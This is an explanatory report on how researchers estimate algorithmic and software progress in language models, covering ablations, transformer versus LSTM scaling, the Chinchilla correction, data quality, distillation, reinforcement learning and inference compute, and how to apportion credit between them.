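*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids much of this problem by estimating k within a single family of models that all share the same software. When the study instead estimated k from all models together, compute looked more valuable and the estimate of software progress fell from 6-fold to 2.7-fold a year. The researchers had expected a bias in that direction because later models tend to have both more compute and better software. However, the single-family estimate of k uses only twelve models.

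### Why "several times a year" is still plausible

Ho concludes that the evidence is "pretty shoddy" but still thinks severalfold software progress per year is likely, mainly because different approaches all allow for it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the studies share researchers, data and the same basic formula. The price estimate is a better check because it doesn't rely on figures for training compute. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b also suggests a similar rate, without a large statistical model.

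People inside AI companies can see results that outsiders cannot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that algorithmic gains are about 4-fold a year.

Ho's own best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. His guess is higher than most published estimates, partly because it includes post-training. Those estimates capture post-training poorly because developers reveal little about how much compute they spend on it. He adds that he might give a different number on another day.

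Ten-fold a year may be too high for algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, although Ho notes that the two designs are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data and from methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gave a much lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year. This was a weighted average of the price estimate, which received half the weight, and the results of Ho and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu, and a set of laboratory experiments. Tadepalli was mainly interested in the cost of running models, so his figure and Ho's do not measure quite the same thing.

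The evidence rules out very slow progress better than it sets an upper limit. Most of the published intervals exclude a standstill, although Whitfill's objection means that even their lower ends are uncertain. The upper ends can be very high. In Ho's 2026 post, the 2024 study's interval, recalculated with updated data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of what it will cost to train a dangerous ability in a few years. Suppose the training takes 10^26 FLOP today. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, after four years it would take about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $5.6 million at the rental prices in the previous section. At 10-fold a year, it would take 10^22 FLOP and cost about $22,000. Both figures assume that the savings carry over to much smaller runs, and Ho and colleagues warn that their data do not show this.

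## Testing algorithmic gains by experiment

Published models differ in so many ways that outsiders can rarely tell which change saved compute. Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own models and changing one thing at a time. In an ablation, they take a modern training recipe, swap one improvement for the older method it replaced, and retrain the model. The retrained model usually has a higher error. The researchers then work out how many times as much compute it needs to match the original, and this multiple is the improvement's compute-equivalent gain.

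In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used ablations to look for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published models. In small models they found less than a tenfold gain. They then tested whether some improvements save more compute in larger training runs.

### Removing one improvement at a time

The ablations used a transformer with 3.6 million weights, trained on 20 tokens of web text per weight. Training it takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP by the usual formula, while the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26. Gundlach and colleagues compared the versions at the lowest error that all of them could reach.

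The largest gain from a single change was 1.87, from applying normalisation before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. AdamW, the standard optimiser (a rule for turning errors into weight adjustments), had a gain of 1.67 over an older one. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent each token's position, had a gain of 1.44, and a newer formula for how single units respond to their input had a gain of 1.17. Changing how the size of the weight adjustments varies during training made less than 5% difference.

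If these gains were independent, they would multiply. Their product, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, is 21.7, but the modern transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. The parts of a training recipe work together, so bringing back one old part can do more damage than bringing back the whole old recipe. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

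The amount of overlap between the gains from different algorithmic changes is uncertain. For four changes made since the first transformers, the separate gains multiply to a factor of 3.55. Curves fitted to models of many sizes give a joint gain of only 1.33, while individual training runs give 2.7.

Gundlach and colleagues used rough figures from other research for three improvements they did not test. These were 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76. Even that total, which assumes the added gains do not overlap, is about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold estimate.

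### An advantage that grows with compute

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. Because each step depends on the previous one, developers cannot easily spread the work across many chips. A transformer uses attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones. It can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, although the computation needed for these comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length.

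Records of published models are too sparse to show whether such a change saves more compute in larger runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows for this but had too little data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it by training transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. According to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the training runs used 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTMs below 10^17.

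For each design, the team fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute:

transformer error = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM error = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated floor below which error cannot fall. Because the transformer has the larger exponent, its error falls towards the floor faster. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Dividing this by C shows that the transformer's advantage grows as about C^0.39.

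Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4, so an advantage of 7.9 becomes about 19 in a run ten times as large and about 47 in a run a hundred times as large. Later refinements did not produce an advantage that grew with compute in this way. A transformer built to resemble the 2017 original had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and changing the optimiser barely changed the exponent.

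### The Chinchilla correction

Another improvement that grew with scale was a better way to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured very large models trained on relatively little data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that data should grow about as fast as model size, and they trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate it.

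For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the older rule recommends about 41 billion weights and 40 billion tokens. The later formula, in the version Gundlach and colleagues use, recommends about 5 billion weights and 320 billion tokens. They calculated the gain from this correction using the two formulas and did not train models to measure it. Their equation gives a gain of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

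This growth may explain why the mistake lasted two years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the mistake did developers little harm until their training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they use for 2023. The combined gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Because gains multiply, they measure each one's share by its logarithm. The 352-fold gain from the move to transformers, for example, has a share of ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%.

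| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, under the older scaling rule | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

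The total also depends heavily on the size of the run. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably used more than a thousand times as much compute as the budget in the table, so the same extrapolation would give it a much larger gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from ten years of Moore's law.

### One series of models, two growth rates

Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time but no new ideas. If an analyst measures each model against an LSTM, the compute-equivalent gain will still grow every year, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute. Gundlach and colleagues put this growth at about 63% a year.

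Another analyst measures the same models against a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token. If a mixture of experts always halves the compute needed, the gain is a factor of 2 every year, so its growth rate is zero.

Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence. The 63% also depends on how fast the developer adds compute. With their exponents, it corresponds to compute growing about 3.5-fold a year, since 3.5^0.39 is about 1.63. The unchanged method would appear to improve by about 87% a year if compute grew fivefold a year, and not at all if the developer stopped adding compute.

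A "rate of algorithmic progress" therefore means little unless the analyst states the older method used for comparison and the compute of each model. The rate can be high because researchers keep finding better methods, or because developers keep applying one good method in larger runs. Forecasters need to distinguish these causes to predict what will happen if compute stops growing.

Byrnes uses this argument to challenge the common estimate that the compute requirement halves every eight months. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning method have yielded less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. His post relies largely on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence. One commenter objected that the data used by Ho and colleagues include many models from after 2018, so a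 statistical fit should find no progress if later models were no better for the same compute. But the commenter also noted that later models tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and compute.

The zero growth rate against a dense transformer assumes that the advantage of a mixture of experts does not grow with compute, which now looks doubtful. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that this advantage does grow. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP for a suitable design. To check this, they trained a mixture of experts that uses 0.85 billion weights per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, although the dense model used about seven times as much compute.

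A series of such models would show some growth even against a dense transformer. This weakens the example, but the argument still holds, because a method shows no growth against any reference whose error falls at the same rate as its own when compute increases.

Reference dependence also affects rules that cap the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would limit runs to 10^24 FLOP but assumes that the compute needed for a given ability will fall threefold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the fall would be slower under a cap, because much of the past gain came from larger runs. If so, the cap would lose its effect more slowly than expected, which would weaken the case for also restricting research.

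### Sorting improvements by the compute they need

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also separate improvements by how they respond to scale. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about as much in small runs as in large ones. A compute-dependent improvement helps little or even does harm in small runs, but helps a great deal in large ones.

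The team first classified seven well-known improvements using published results. It judged the transformer (a gain of 20 to 50) and mixtures of experts (7 to 11) to be compute-dependent. Rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which it judged compute-independent, each had a gain of about 1.7.

The transformer estimate comes from translation systems of 2017. The best rival system for English to French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, while a basic transformer took 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. The upper figure of 50 is less reliable because it compares a larger transformer with an ensemble, a group of models working together, which takes more compute to train than one model.

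Sanderson and colleagues then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They added improvements to a plain baseline and recorded the compute-equivalent gain, where a value below 1 means the change wasted compute.

| Change | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
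| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention are simplified forms of attention that save memory or computation. Both did better in the larger model, as the theory predicts, but neither beat the baseline according to the reported gains. These figures are hard to interpret because both methods ended with a lower error than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's own definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

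The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent improvements also changed with scale, falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results do not support treating these gains as constant.

FlashAttention speeds up training in a way that a FLOP count misses. It rearranges the attention calculation to suit the chip's memory. This hardly changes the number of operations, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

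In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, working with Sanderson, estimates that compute-dependent improvements may account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. Josephson does not measure shares in logarithms, so this figure is not comparable with the 88% found by Gundlach and colleagues. Both studies identify the transformer as the most important change.

Researchers may not need a full-sized run to find such an improvement. Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that they may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal effects that most outside researchers cannot afford to look for.

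The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer extrapolates in practice. The team trains a baseline at several sizes, which it calls a scaling ladder, and fits a scaling law to the results. It then measures the compute-equivalent gain of every proposed change to pre-training at each size. The team accepts a change only if it reliably saves compute across sizes and does not make training unstable or lower benchmark results.

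### How much depends on the LSTM curve

The 3,360-fold total relies on extrapolating the LSTM curve across five orders of magnitude, from less than 10^17 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

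When they changed the exponent without fixing that point, the range widened to between 17 and 2.16 million. That test is less informative because it also changes the errors predicted for the small models they had trained. In both tests, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain. The evidence that these two changes mattered most is therefore stronger than the evidence for the total gain, which the team has already revised. Gundlach and colleagues gave the total as 6,930, about twice the current figure, in the abstract listed for the 2026 ICML conference.

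Research on speech recognition supports the basic pattern. Droppo and Elibol's *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) found that LSTMs did better at small sizes but transformers improved faster with compute, with exponents of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. At those rates, ten times the compute would multiply the transformer's advantage by only about 1.5, compared with 2.4 for text. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size may vary a lot between tasks.

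Poor tuning could exaggerate the gap. Before training a model, researchers choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the size of the weight adjustments. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that a model's scaling law looks worse if these settings do not change correctly with its size. If Gundlach and colleagues' settings suited small LSTMs better than large ones, part of the transformer's growing advantage would be an artefact of the tuning.

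One of the team's checks shows how much a single setting can matter. Earlier research recommended training LSTMs with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A small LSTM reached an error of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On the fitted LSTM curve, getting the same improvement by scaling up would take roughly eight times as much compute. The team stopped using dropout, tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one. But there is little research on how to scale LSTMs, so nobody knows how much further tuning would help them.

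Similar problems have affected claims about newer methods. Researchers had claimed that new optimisers sped up training by 1.4 to 2 times. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that adjusting one setting in a popular baseline could make training up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned baseline, the best of the new optimisers sped up training by up to 1.4 times in models with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion.

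Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse during training. This is a problem for the estimates by Sanderson and colleagues, who calculated gains from the point at which a model first matched the baseline's final error, often partway through its run.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap between transformers and an older LSTM, and that gap may not apply to every network that reads text in order. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the xLSTM, a redesigned descendant of the LSTM, consistently reaches a lower error than a transformer for the same compute. This does not change the historical comparison, because developers did not have the xLSTM when they switched to transformers.

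### Improvements the experiments missed

A commenter on Byrnes's post raised another objection, that the field had produced more than 40 innovations and Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six. A team member replied that several of the commenter's examples fall outside the period the team was trying to explain, which ends in mid-2023. This is a fair defence of the historical estimate, but the cutoff limits what can be learned from the experiments about current progress.

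Gundlach, the lead author, later used the NanoGPT speedrun to look for improvements the experiments might have missed. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates from the contest's records that efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, the gain from 2019 to 2023 would be 6.77-fold, while the earlier experiments predict only 2.85-fold. Gundlach thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations.

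The contest may overstate the shortfall. It began in 2024, so the figure for 2019 to 2023 assumes that progress in those years matched the longer average. Contestants also tune their methods for one model size, and some of their tricks may not work in larger models.

Scale dependence also fails to explain some recent progress. If most efficiency gains came from applying a few old ideas in ever larger runs, the gains should have slowed when training compute stopped growing quickly. But Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

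## Accounting for data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

When forecasters divide AI progress between hardware and algorithms, better training data does not clearly fit in either category. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are also hard to classify, because each combines a new method with extra compute. Much of the recent improvement in language models came from these changes, so how forecasters classify them can determine whether hardware or algorithms appear to have contributed more.

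### Testing new data against new methods

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters should count data separately from compute and algorithms. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models, whose architecture and training setup he calls practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to its training data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba used a larger collection that included vast amounts of artificial maths problems, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those in benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

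Millidge wrote from experience and offered little detailed evidence. He proposed checking his view by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han (September 2026), writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, reported a version of this experiment.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and was filtered with much more sophisticated methods. Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and collections on compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best balance of model size and data each time.

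Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They did not compare error in predicting text because the models had learned from different text, which would have made the comparison unfair. They then calculated how much less compute the newer recipes and data needed to reach the same score. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

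Patel and Han put the combined gain from newer recipes and newer data at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the two gains were independent, the newest recipe and data together would need 44 times less compute than the oldest pair, so the savings overlap a good deal. Patel and Han still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and another for the data explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. Effects on scores can add up even when compute savings do not multiply.

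The experiment's largest training run was about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which can absorb rougher text, than for small ones, which have little capacity to waste on junk. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating that text dozens of times works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

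They also think model research was valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Changes such as better normalisation and FlashAttention reduce these problems, but they do little for a small run that would have finished anyway.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Much of its material probably doesn't help much on a test of general English, and it might have done better on a coding benchmark. Patel and Han also expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars, because they tuned only a few training settings.

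Their combined rate is well below the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from improvements the experiment could not measure, such as better tokenisers and methods that help only in large runs. The experiment also left out data written by experts or by other models. Most of its collections are different selections from the same archive of web pages, so the 12-fold gain mainly reflects better selection. It does not show whether developers can keep finding enough new data.

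### Training on the output of other models

Synthetic data is training material that a program generates, often with a language model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on either the written answers of a larger "teacher" model or the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The written answers can give the student thousands of clear worked solutions to a type of problem that web pages rarely explain well.

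Synthetic data can also consist of tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the company behind the Cursor coding tool, describes giving an AI agent a working program and asking it to remove a feature. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and the program's tests check the result. Composer 2.5 started from the same base model as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. But Cursor also scaled up training and introduced a new learning method, so the improvement over Composer 2 does not show how much the additional tasks contributed.

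The apparent software gain from distillation depends on whether analysts count the teacher's training compute, which they usually leave out. Suppose a teacher took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a student comes close to its ability after 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the student's training gives a gain of about 10-fold. Adding the teacher's training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the teacher took on its own. If ten such students share the teacher's cost, each one accounts for 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the gain is 5-fold. (All these figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of running the teacher.)

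Sometimes the teacher model belongs to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. A count of MiniMax's training compute would not include the compute used to train Claude.

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers distillation and synthetic data the strongest part of Millidge's case. But he is not sure the numbers support it, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

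### How reinforcement learning produced reasoning models

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same problem and a program checks them. Suppose it writes 16 answers to a maths problem, four of them correct, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward is then 0.25. Each correct answer scored 0.75 above the average, so training makes its tokens more likely, while each wrong answer scored 0.25 below, so its tokens become less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to use a longer chain of thought well.

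If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. Millidge counts the success of reinforcement learning as partly a data gain because better pre-training had made models good enough to earn some reward.

OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match it. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute corresponding to o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed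 about 9 times as much pre-training compute.

Estimates for other benchmarks and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. Companies rarely disclose which base model a reasoning model started from, so some of the pairs are guesses. Other improvements made at the same time could also distort the comparison.

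The gain was uneven, and about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped greatly with competition maths but hardly at all with guessing where someone took a photograph. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that a program can check, which are also the tasks that suit reinforcement learning best. A tenfold gain on them may therefore overstate the benefit for other work.

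Some of the credit may also belong to pre-training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them either one attempt at each problem or 1,024. Usually, and especially in maths, the trained model solved more problems than the base model with one attempt but fewer with 1,024. Training had made it more reliable on a narrower set of problems. On a planning task called BoxNet, though, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Reinforcement learning can therefore expand the range of problems a model solves within a realistic number of attempts.

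Better pre-training also makes reinforcement learning more effective. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to improve them on chess puzzles. Models with lower error after pre-training did better with the same reinforcement learning compute, and models pre-trained on more games improved faster. In a formula fitted to the results, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million.

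Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model trained on maths, and Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pre-training error also improved the later results of Cursor's coding model. If a developer improves both stages, some of the gain comes only from combining the improvements, so assigning that part to either stage is arbitrary.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

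Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. A developer could therefore triple post-training at little cost, and the new reasoning methods made this at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with hypothetical figures. If a model like GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget.

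Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because using them on GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more post-training data, and it was under pressure from competitors, particularly from Anthropic's coding models. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute still rose in 2025, to about $9 billion.

Reinforcement learning can also make a gain from extra compute look like a gain from software. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training amount. An analyst who tracks total training compute will credit almost all of the resulting improvement to software, even if the developer changed only the amount of compute.

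Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute 5.5-fold, so the growth shows up clearly in the total. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. Some developers have since reached this point. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested roughly equal amounts for Grok 4. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, and more compute for post-training than for pre-training the base model.

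Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. According to Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest run yet, with pre-training on more than 100,000 chips. The report does not give how much of the run went to post-training.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how results improve with reinforcement learning compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

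R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of test problems a model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute. R₀ is its starting share, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible improvement, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example with R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the model solves 40% of the problems at C_mid, 50% at three times that compute and 56% at nine times.

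A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the results at 100,000. Some changes in method mainly helped the model approach its performance ceiling faster, while others raised the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of compute would reach 0.55 on the old curve, so the improvement has no finite compute-equivalent gain at that level, and credit for a change like this can't be divided in units of compute.

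These ceilings are extrapolations, however, and Shen and colleagues warn that they are unreliable unless a run gets close to its limit. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that results also vary with the combination of base model and training problems, not just with compute. Cheng and colleagues find that fitted curves predict later performance better for some subjects and training mixtures than for others.

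### Paying for capability with longer answers

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the benefits of longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published for o1. On a competition maths test, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

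One reason may be that a pass-or-fail reward contains very little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that if an attempt at a task takes a million tokens, the model receives at most one bit of information from it. In pre-training, by contrast, the model can learn from every token.

A developer pays for reinforcement learning once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to produce and a better one, 30 times as long, costs 30 cents. Over 100 million queries, the longer answers cost an extra $29 million, even if training costs the same.

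This extra cost can fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult maths benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost, even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because of cheaper chips.

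The same article disputes Ord's 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord had few data points. Khatri and colleagues found that better training methods can also make reinforcement learning more efficient. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the benefit comes from making longer answers useful.

The improvement from longer reasoning depends on both chip time and training methods, but if we count only training compute, all of it appears to come from software. If a later model reaches the same score with shorter answers, better software has replaced some of the inference compute that the capability first required.

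### A rule for dividing the credit

A consistent rule is to credit each gain to whatever the developer changed, while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

| What the developer changed | Where the gain belongs | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training or reinforcement learning | Training compute | Method, data and answer length |
| Better architecture or training method | Algorithms | Data, training compute and answer length |
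| Better-filtered, expert or synthetic data | Data, with any teacher's compute listed separately | Method, training compute and answer length |
| Longer answers from the same model | Inference compute | The trained model |
| Shorter answers for the same score | Software | Score and hardware |

If two changes help only when used together, their gain belongs in a joint category. Crediting the whole gain to one change would hide that a developer needs both.

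The improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much the accounting method matters. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking scored 34 percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 on a set of difficult school competition problems. Ho and Berg treated Claude 3.5 as the base model of Claude 3.7 and used Claude 3.7 without extended thinking to separate the effects of training and longer reasoning. They converted scores on several benchmarks into equivalent training compute and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning.

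In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used the same data but compared the models at equal answer length, because Claude 3.7 writes about twice as much as Claude 3.5 even without extended thinking. He credited training with 6 of the 34 points and longer reasoning with the other 28, or 82%. On two other benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

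Ord's 28 points still depend on training, because reinforcement learning taught the model to use answers up to 30 times as long. If Claude 3.5 would have gained nothing from longer answers, the 28 points belong in the joint category. In that case, a competitor that copied the training but lacked the chips for longer answers would gain only 6 points, and one with plenty of chips but the old model would gain none.

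## Dividing the credit between chips, spending and software

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software gains, so the obvious ways of dividing the credit for its growth give inconsistent answers.

### Why shares use logarithms

Suppose a developer's training compute grows 100-fold and its software becomes 10 times as efficient (invented figures). Effective compute grows from 1 unit to 1,000, whichever improvement comes first. If compute grows first, it adds 99 units and the better software then adds 900. If the software improves first, it adds 9 units and the extra compute then adds 990. Compute gets about 10% of the credit in the first case and 99% in the second.

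Logarithms remove this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A 100-fold increase in compute is two tenfold steps and the other 10-fold increase is one, so compute accounts for two of the three steps, or 67%, whichever increase is counted first. If growth rates are steady, the shares are also the same over one year as over ten.

Logarithms are also suitable because, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. By the paper's formula, fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 0.27 units of capability a year, while better software adds about 0.30 with compute held fixed. Software's share is 52% whether measured in units of capability or logarithms of effective compute. The two shares no longer match when capability is measured by exam scores, which cannot exceed 100%, or by text-prediction error,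 which falls more slowly as compute grows.

### Splitting a gain that needs both causes

A Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, divides the credit for these other measures. The analyst adds the causes one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one changes the measure, and averages each cause's results across all the orders.

Suppose an old model scores 20 on a test. More compute alone would raise the score to 40, a better method alone would raise it to 30, and both together would raise it to 80.

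| Order | Added by compute | Added by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 20 | 40 |
| Method first | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

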